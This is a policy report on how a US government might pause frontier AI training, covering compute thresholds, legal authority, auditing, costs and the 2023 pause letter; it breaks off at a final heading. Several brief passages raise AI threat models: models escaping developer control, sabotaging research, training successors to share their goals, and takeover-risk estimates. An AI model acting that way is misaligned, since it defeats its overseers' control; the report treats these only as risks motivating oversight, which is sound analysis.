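# Pausing frontier AI training by national executive action: company responses and legal routes

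## What a government pause on AI training would mean

A pause on frontier AI training is a temporary, industry-wide halt to the largest computations that produce new AI models. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, which only a handful of companies train. A government might want a pause if it feared that the next models would help attackers or escape their developers' control before adequate safeguards existed. As of December 2026, no government is known to have asked AI companies for a pause. However, people commonly use the word for several different measures, some of which governments already take.

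### How developers build a frontier model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, thousands of specialised chips process a huge amount of text and computer code. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After weeks or months, the model can continue almost any text, but it is still a poor assistant.

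In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or repairs to a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage has grown in importance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which tracks the best score on an index of many tests, dates a 90% acceleration in progress to April 2024, roughly when leading companies began to focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but it suggests that a rule against pretraining alone would leave a major source of progress untouched. For the purposes of a pause, a training run therefore includes both stages.

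AI developers do a great deal of smaller work around their large training runs. In a text reposted by the site 53AI, Anthropic, which makes Claude, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code and supervise the training, while researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide which ideas to try next. Many of these experiments are small training runs, which could continue under a halt that applied only above a certain size.

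Inference is running a finished model to answer a user's question or carry out a task. The same chips can often handle both training and inference, so a company that stopped training could use much of its hardware to serve paying customers. The two overlap, however, because reinforcement learning, a training method, involves a lot of inference. The model has to produce attempts before anything can score them.

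### Why governments count computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of hardware speed. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 FLOP in about eleven and a half days.

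Governments have already written thresholds for total training computation into rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. A company that crossed either threshold took on duties such as reporting or risk assessment but could continue training. A pause would prohibit training above a threshold of this kind.

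One reason to count operations is that a company planning a very large run knows roughly how much computation it will use, whereas nobody can test the finished model until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests of dangerous abilities can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Outsiders can in principle audit computation, and it has tracked ability well enough to serve as a rough proxy. The paper cites a 1.5-billion-fold increase over fourteen years in the computation used to train top models.

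They write as advocates (one belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt), but they concede that the main weakness of a fixed computation threshold is that it goes out of date as better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. They propose an expert panel with the power to revise the threshold quickly, using broad capability tests to see when a model has matched earlier ones with less computation. This would keep the threshold useful for longer, but it would also require more judgement, and the rule's main attraction was that it required so little.

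### Training, internal use and release

A government can hold back a new model during training, when the company's own staff begin to use it, or just before its release to customers, and the consequences differ a good deal depending on which it chooses.

A halt to training keeps the company from building a more capable model, at least for now, while existing models stay in service. The company can save the weights of a half-finished run and resume from the same point later, so the measure is reversible, but idle or redirected chips cost money and the company may lose customers because of the delay.

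Limits on internal use apply to models that already exist. AI companies use their own models to write code and help with research, sometimes before releasing them, so a strong internal model can speed up work on its successor. One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let companies use AI in their research and development only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. New training runs would continue, but with help only from older models.

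A release hold keeps a finished model from customers or other outsiders. It can prevent misuse by the public, but someone could still steal the model, and the developer may still use it internally. The White House has made at least one similar request. In September 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British government testers until US systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request did not require either company to stop training.

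The AI Futures Project defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. A pause is the extreme case, while a slowdown would let some progress continue. In one of the group's examples, companies would have to spend all their computation on inference for outside customers. They could do no frontier training, and capability would largely stop advancing, apart from gains in efficiency and data that companies had stockpiled. In another, 70% would go to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for improving models, so progress would continue at a reduced rate. The all-inference rule is also stricter than a compute threshold because it would end small experiments as well as large runs.

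People in the industry distinguish between pausing AI development and slowing it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. It would therefore be wrong to count him among industry leaders who support a pause.

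### Requests, pressure and orders

How a government backs its demand matters as much as what it demands. A company can refuse a non-binding request without legal penalty, though officials can add financial pressure by hinting that contracts or subsidies depend on the company's answer. A binding order is based on a statute or the Constitution, and a court can enforce it.

If the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX to stop work on their next models until the government understood what those models could do, the companies might interpret the request differently. One might halt its training run. Another might finish the run but promise not to release the model, and a third might also bar its own engineers from using it. All of them could say in good faith that they had agreed to the request. A usable request would have to specify the activity to be paused, the size of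 training run it covers and the date it ends.

On its own, the call is a non-binding request, so a company that declines breaks no law and the government has nothing to enforce in court. If the caller mentions that the Defense Department will soon review its AI contracts, the company still has no legal duty to pause, but refusing could put its government business at risk. That risk matters more to a company that sells heavily to government than to one that earns most of its revenue from advertising. If the caller says instead that the Commerce Secretary will issue an order in the morning under a named statute, the company's lawyers will examine whether the statute covers training, and they can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order that would stop the government from acting while the case proceeds.

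An agreement among the five companies to pause training could breach US antitrust law, which can restrict competitors from jointly holding back production. Informal encouragement from an official would not by itself exempt them. Five separate decisions to comply would be legally safer than a pact but harder to get, because each company would be stopping without any assurance about its rivals.

Practice in 2026 falls between these categories. The safety commitments that six companies made at the White House in September are "morally binding" in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls them "nonbinding", which accurately describes their legal force. The administration's scheme for testing new models is also voluntary,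 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes it as de facto licensing. A company may feel unable to refuse a government request even if no court would enforce it.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's signed, written direction to federal agencies. It can change what the government does, including which AI products agencies buy and, within procurement law, what conditions they attach to new contracts. It can also direct an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted, which is the main way orders affect private companies. Biden's 2023 order, for example, applied to AI developers through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence.

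A president cannot create a crime, set a fine or command a private company just by signing an order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3, holding that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power.

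An executive order on pausing AI training might therefore do little more than appeal to companies, or it might use a statutory power. Readers would have to check the authority behind each instruction to know which. Orders are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump issued his own order on "super intelligence" in September 2026, alongside the voluntary industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

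### Which companies, and which governments

The White House already has a working list of companies it could ask to pause. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI. Nvidia trains models, but its main business is the chips the others depend on. A serious request would probably also have to go to the cloud companies that rent out computing power, such as Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models.

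The United States is the main case because its government has jurisdiction over most of the companies at the frontier and over the designer of most of their chips. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could require US companies to pace development today with "essentially no further preparation". That is a judgement about practicality, not legal authority. The group also expects a purely American measure to slow Chinese developers somewhat, since they would have less capable US models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Chinese companies could still do their own research.

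Other governments have different powers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly govern services offered to the public, many of which need security assessments and registration, and they exempt research that a developer keeps in-house. The Chinese state can do much more informally. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, the *Financial Times* reported. The government could tell companies to stop training in the same way, and a court challenge would be unlikely to succeed. The European Commission's powers are more formal and, for this purpose, narrower. Under the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,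 whichever is higher. The Act has no express power to halt a training run, and it largely excludes research and development done before a model is placed on the market. The Commission could therefore keep an American model out of the EU while its developer continued to train the next one in the United States.

### The position in December 2026

The US government is not close to asking for a halt. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), and the accord that followed concerns audits and internal controls. On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's main goals, beginning with the hiring of outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Three bills in Congress, none of which is law, would go further, and one would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders (Hashim,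 Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The nearest thing to a pause has come from a company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. The delay applies only to pretraining and does not bind other developers, such as OpenAI or Google. Anthropic can also end it without anyone's permission.

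## How a halt above a compute threshold would work

A usable order has to set the threshold as a specific number of operations, identify the companies it binds, and specify what happens to training runs already under way and how training can resume. An order that only said to "stop training powerful models" would leave the companies' lawyers to define every important term.

### The terms of an order

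Suppose the main clause forbids, for 90 days, any training computation that takes a model's cumulative total above 10^26 FLOP. The cumulative total includes all the computation behind the starting weights. Otherwise, a company could train a model to just under the limit, declare it finished and begin a "new" run from the same weights the next day. But this rule would also prevent any further training of a model already above the limit, even a small adjustment to stop it from helping with a newly discovered type of cyberattack. Drafters would probably want to allow minor updates and require companies to report each one to the government.

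The order could name the companies it binds, which is quick, but a list would miss any other start-up that rents enough chips to train a frontier model. It could instead apply above a set level of computing capacity. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that proposals use a figure of 10^20 operations per second for a single cluster, which is the theoretical speed of 100,000 chips at 10^15 each. Either version would have to cover subsidiaries, contractors and data centres abroad, because a company could otherwise pay someone else to do the training run.

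The order would need a separate rule for training runs already in progress. If companies could finish them, rumours of a pause would prompt everyone to start early, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes only about a month on a large cluster. An immediate stop avoids this rush, and a company that saves its weights loses little besides time. Finished models that remain in-house are harder to deal with. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If the order paused only training, Anthropic's staff could still use all three to prepare the next run.

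Safety researchers would ask for an exemption, but they would not need one to test finished models, which is inference, or to run the many safety experiments that involve training far below 10^26 FLOP. Exempting larger runs would be risky because, as the AI Futures Project points out, most research mixes safety with capability, and the company knows much more about the mixture than any regulator does.

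The order also has to specify how the pause ends. A fixed date lets companies plan, but the government may have learned nothing by then. Letting companies restart only once they meet certain conditions ties the restart to results, but the pause may never end. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a condition that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested companies adopt on their own. Each would promise not to pass an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. A government could use the same condition, but it would have to specify the test and name the official who decides whether a company has passed. One compromise is for the pause to lapse after 90 days unless that official publishes reasons to extend it.

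### From chips to operations

The size of a training run is the product of four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation:

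100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 10,000 chips the same run would take about 290 days, and with a million it would take less than three days. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 145 days on the 100,000-chip cluster.

Chips also work faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives Nvidia's H100 a theoretical speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, roughly double its speed with 16-bit ones. At the higher speed and the same utilisation, the example run would finish in about 15 days. An inspector who knew only how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two.

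The 29-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it costs about $175 million, a small part of a frontier company's budget.

### Whether 10^26 FLOP catches the frontier

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have permitted much of the progress of 2026. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released that year used less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Some leading models may still exceed the limit. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more.

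Other companies may also use more compute. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with about 10^27 FLOP. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that his company trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot check, because most of them keep their figures secret. A government that based a threshold on public estimates would also have to guess how much compute these companies use.

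The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish argues there that relying on 10^26 has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and favour the best-funded ones. Anthropic's proposal partly answers this by covering only large developers. The objection is stronger against a pause than against a reporting rule like President Biden's in 2023, because a small company can file a report but may not survive a ban. A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. A cluster of 10,000 of the chips in the example would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors would have many more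 clusters to watch.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale to compare models evaluated on different ones, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match a given model with a sixth of the compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two.

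| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed to match a present-day 10^26 model | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time on the 100,000-chip cluster | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |
| Present-day equivalent of a run at the 10^26 limit | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Over a 90-day pause, the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall by about 36%, which would weaken the threshold moderately. If the government kept renewing the pause, it would have to halve the threshold every four or five months to hold the permitted level of capability constant.

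*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives a much higher estimate, that the computation needed to match an earlier model falls sixtyfold a year. A reader objected that the data included models such as Grok 3, whose developers had probably used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which made any efficient successor look like a great advance. The reader expected that removing those models would bring the result close to earlier estimates. Sixfold is the more defensible figure for a drafter to use, although an unusually inefficient model could still be matched much faster.

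A pause might also slow improvement in methods, but the evidence is mixed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation went into developing each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett doubts that caps on computation alone would slow improvement enough.

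Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is more optimistic about limits on research computation. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45, so a company that lost nine-tenths of its research computation but kept the same labour would progress at about 35% of its former rate. However, a threshold for individual runs need not reduce research computation. A company could move the chips from one prohibited run to hundreds of permitted experiments, some of which would produce the methods that make the threshold obsolete.

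### Which operations to count

Reinforcement learning complicates the count because a small amount of it can have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a collaboration with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high. OpenAI probably built o1-high by giving GPT-4o additional training in reasoning, which likely took less than a tenth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%, partly because it also spent longer reasoning about each answer. A rule that allowed "minor updates" of up to 10% of pretraining computation could let through an advance of this size.

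Distillation makes it unclear which computation should count toward the threshold. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. If an order counted only the student's run, a company could stay under the limit while drawing on a model far above it. Counting the teacher's run as well would put almost every small model derived from a frontier model over the limit, including ones that pose little danger.

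Developers also train models on text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing that text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The European Union's AI Act counts the computation used to produce such text, while Biden's 2023 order did not. According to Epoch AI, current rules leave out the computation behind reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

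Companies could also avoid the threshold by splitting their work. They might train several specialised models, each under the limit, and combine them into one product, or divide the preparation of a single model among subsidiaries. Counting the compute from related runs together would catch the obvious cases, but inspectors would have to trace which runs contributed to which product, and the rule would no longer be simple.

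Epoch AI still sees a use for thresholds, because they can identify models that deserve a closer look without predicting exactly what those models can do. A pause requires a more accurate threshold, because it separates lawful training from unlawful training. If the threshold catches the wrong model, a reporting rule creates some paperwork for the developer, while a pause stops the training.

Pachocki's proposed limit would use pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Loss falls when a company adds chips or finds better methods, so a limit on loss would not go out of date the way a limit on FLOP would. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could use that technique to make a model much better at science or programming without changing the model's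 loss.

### The AI Futures Project's alternatives

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would avoid many of these counting problems by regulating how a company uses all its chips. They start with a pause as a stopgap and move towards rules that need more preparation. The group describes the proposals as tentative and says they took less than a week to produce.

For the pause itself, the group suggests the all-inference rule, with any chips customers do not need left idle. The rule is easy to state, and an auditor needs to find only one frontier training job to establish a violation. A determined company could still prepare by generating training data in advance. It could also have a friendly customer generate and grade answers and send them back. The group would therefore prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

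Under the milder split, with 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. The regulator would then not have to judge which experiments are about safety, because a company that used this share to improve its own models would be paying for computation that benefited its competitors. The group admits that companies might keep their best code out of the published research, making it less relevant to real models. It suggests starting the safety share at 5%, letting auditors approve redactions, and raising the share once the arrangement works. Its modelling also assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as the remaining 5% of computation, which companies could openly spend on improving capabilities.

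A 25% share could require Anthropic to devote roughly six times as much of its computation to safety. The company estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development computation in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development accounted for about two-thirds of the company's computation, safety received about 4% of the total. The group's own main criticism is that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are relatively weak. It thinks that time is worth more later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

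The nine-month age limit on models used in research would put more of the delay at that later stage. It would postpone when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also tend to get models before companies relied on them internally, which would give society more warning. People who doubt that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

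The main difficulty is enforcement, because auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing amounted to AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post added that new capabilities would build up for months without real-world evidence about whether the models behaved as intended, and that companies and auditors could disagree about when training had ended. Such disagreement is a serious problem for models that developers keep improving with reinforcement learning, because their training may have no natural end.

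The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the danger from a company's operations over a set period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% without the rule and about 40% with it. It calculates that 40% is equivalent to roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

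The total risk depends heavily on how long the transition lasts. If the monthly risks are independent, three companies each running a 1% monthly risk produce a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months. If the rule succeeded in stretching the transition to 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would permit a total of about 60%. The group calls the 1% figure "enormously high" in one sense, and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

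A ceiling on estimated risk would reward any measure that reduced danger, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but less efficient design, while a compute limit would reward neither. But risk estimates would be subjective, companies would press assessors for favourable ones, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit would be harder to misuse this way, because officials would have to dispute records of chip use that other people could check. It also suits an order that has to work within days, because nobody has to agree on the probability of a catastrophe first.

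### Controls built into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more physical system, a global Compute Pause Button that would restrict access to computing power before anyone could begin a prohibited training run. They sort its eleven mechanisms into technical, traceability and regulatory measures. Most of the mechanisms come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

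The technical measures alter the hardware and include caps on the operations that chips can perform, licences that chips need to run, and limits on which chips can connect to one another. For traceability, a global registry would record who holds advanced chips, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Regulatory measures include export controls and production quotas. The paper compares the system to income tax, which has written rules, tax withheld before wages are paid, and audits afterwards to catch evasion.

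The AI Futures Project relies mainly on people inside the companies, at least for a domestic pause. It thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough, and reserves most hardware controls for international agreements, because a state might tamper with its own data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider all three types of measure essential, and warn that the system is liable to collapse without any one of them. By that standard, an American order issued tomorrow would be incomplete, because officials could demand records and penalise violations but could not, within 90 days, refit the chips already in use. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their proposed mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready.

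### Checking compliance

An auditor with the same access as an employee could read the code that launched a job, see which chips it used and question the engineers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a routine version of this check. The company logs who started each workload, what type of chip it used, how long it ran, and the code and data or the model involved. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate work that improves capabilities from work that does not. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly selected non-capabilities projects, and an outside auditor verifies them. In the paper's illustrative figures, capabilities work falls from 66% of computation to 20% under pacing, while customers receive 51%.

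Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown. They worry most about capabilities work labeled as something else and unlogged work on outside computers. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures.

That 6% uncertainty may be small enough for a slowdown but too large for a halt above 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the 6% refers to a company's total computation, the uncertainty would be worth about $600 million a quarter, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP at the rental price assumed earlier. Auditors would therefore have to look for individual large jobs as well as check the totals.

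Cloud companies can supply some independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from firms such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those firms could tell a government how many chips a customer had reserved and whether they were running, and electricity records would provide another check. The evidence is weaker for Google, which operates its own data centres and would be reporting on itself. Electricity use also doesn't show what the chips are doing, since a busy data centre may be training a model or answering customers' questions. To tell which, inspectors would need workload logs or equipment that monitors the traffic between chips.

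Relying on whistleblowers costs less than any of this and can begin immediately. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing staff and legally protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were severe. A large training run involves many engineers, so it would be hard to hide from everyone in the company, but a small team's mislabelled experiments might escape notice much more easily.

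All of this depends on the company letting inspectors in. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that the best example of employee-level access, which Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR, was voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then restrict access when an audit threatened to interrupt training. Participants in METR's risk report could redact findings or withdraw. The plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed outside evaluators has the same weakness.

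One commenter contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced. The AI Futures Project concedes that creating a government agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. A government making a non-binding request would have to rely on contracts that made access hard to revoke during the pause, and on whatever the cloud companies agreed to share.

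### What 90 days would cost

The cost of a halt depends on how much the order covers. Under a narrow halt, a company might have 100,000 chips reserved for a training run it could no longer perform. If all of them sat idle for 90 days, the wasted capacity would be worth about $540 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, but the company would move most of them to smaller experiments or to customers. A narrow halt is cheap partly because much research could continue.

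A halt that redirected all compute to serving customers would be far more disruptive. The third-quarter figure of $10 billion is a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's compute bill over 90 days. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year, and that serving customers took less than a third. If research and development accounts for 65% of the bill, the halt would free $6.5 billion of capacity.

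The company would then have to find buyers. Based on 2025 figures in Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, Anthropic earned about $1.67 for each dollar it spent on inference, a gross margin of 40%. Applying that ratio to the freed capacity gives a rough range:

| Share of freed capacity sold | Extra revenue | Cost of idle capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6.5 billion |
| 25% | $2.7 billion | $4.9 billion |
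| 50% | $5.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 100% | $10.8 billion | $0 |

If the company sold 60% of the freed capacity, the additional revenue would cover the entire $6.5 billion. That would be difficult at current prices, because customers would have to more than double their use within weeks. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours, so some unmet demand probably exists. Selling a quarter of the capacity, which would raise customer use by about half, seems more plausible than selling all of it. Cutting prices would attract more buyers but bring in less from each. A company could also try to rent its chips to other businesses, though its competitors would be doing the same.

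OpenAI's costs would be on a similar scale. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, 2026), or about $12 billion every 90 days. Its existing products would keep earning money during a halt. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August, or about $10 billion over 90 days.

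Delaying new products could cost a company as much as the idle chips. If a new model would have raised annualized revenue of $40 billion by 25%, a 90-day delay would cost about $2.5 billion in sales. An industry-wide halt would reduce this loss, since customers would have no newer American model to switch to.

Companies could still sell subscriptions, programming tools and model access for other software companies. They could also improve the products around an existing model by giving it better search or coding tools. Unless the order included a release hold, they could launch models that had finished training before the order took effect. Under the narrow halt, they could also train new models below the threshold, as Anthropic did with most of its 2026 models.

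Uncertainty about when a halt would end may be the greatest financial danger. Downing's article puts Anthropic's chip contracts at $800 billion, most of it for capacity the company has yet to use. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) thinks a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. A single 90-day halt with a firm end date might not change that. But lenders who expected the government to renew the halt could reasonably ask for better terms or wait to lend.

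## The 2023 open letter and the White House commitments

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly.

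Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* mentions engineers at Google's DeepMind among the signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not sign. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that people had maliciously added false names before it had proper checks in place, and said that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole text.

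### What the companies did next

No major company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but he said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 and did not announce until May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. OpenAI may therefore have done much of what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons.

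Google is the clearest example of a company that carried on training. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcast *Hard Fork* that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. In May, Google announced that its Gemini model was in training. Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version took more than twice as much computation as training GPT-4.

Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, said he would rather see research speed up than stop for six months. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, rejected the letter's premise. By July, Meta had finished training Llama 2, a weaker model than GPT-4. TechCrunch reported in April that Anthropic was pitching investors a future model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.

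Some signatories kept building too. Musk founded xAI the same month as the letter, and by November it had trained Grok-1, which the company ranked below GPT-4. Stability AI released small language models in April. Neither company broke the letter's terms, because both stayed under its limit, the level of GPT-4. That limit did not hold back developers who were still behind the market leader, and it offered them time to catch up.

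The limit was also impossible to check. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not have known whether its own training run was larger, and the letter did not name anyone to verify this. Google almost certainly did not comply, but nobody knows how many companies did.

### The Brookings objection

The letter's fallback was a government moratorium, but *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that no federal or state body had clear authority to issue one. Its example was the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. A moratorium from the commission would have pushed rivals to stop and restart together, nearly the opposite of its mission. Congress has broad but limited power over commerce, and the commentary saw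 a good though untested argument that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train on lawfully obtained data. It predicted that a moratorium from either an agency or Congress would immediately be challenged in court.

The argument is convincing on the commission but less complete on the president's powers, because it omits the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his AI order that October.

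Brookings also doubted that anyone could enforce a halt. It argued that officials would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, could not easily list who had to certify, and would rarely catch a violator without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses. This argument is now much weaker for the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips that most companies rent from a few cloud providers. A further objection, which remains more convincing, was that people would disagree about whether to extend, lift or replace a six-month moratorium as it neared its end, and that companies could not plan their hiring or investment in the meantime.

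### Eight promises to the White House

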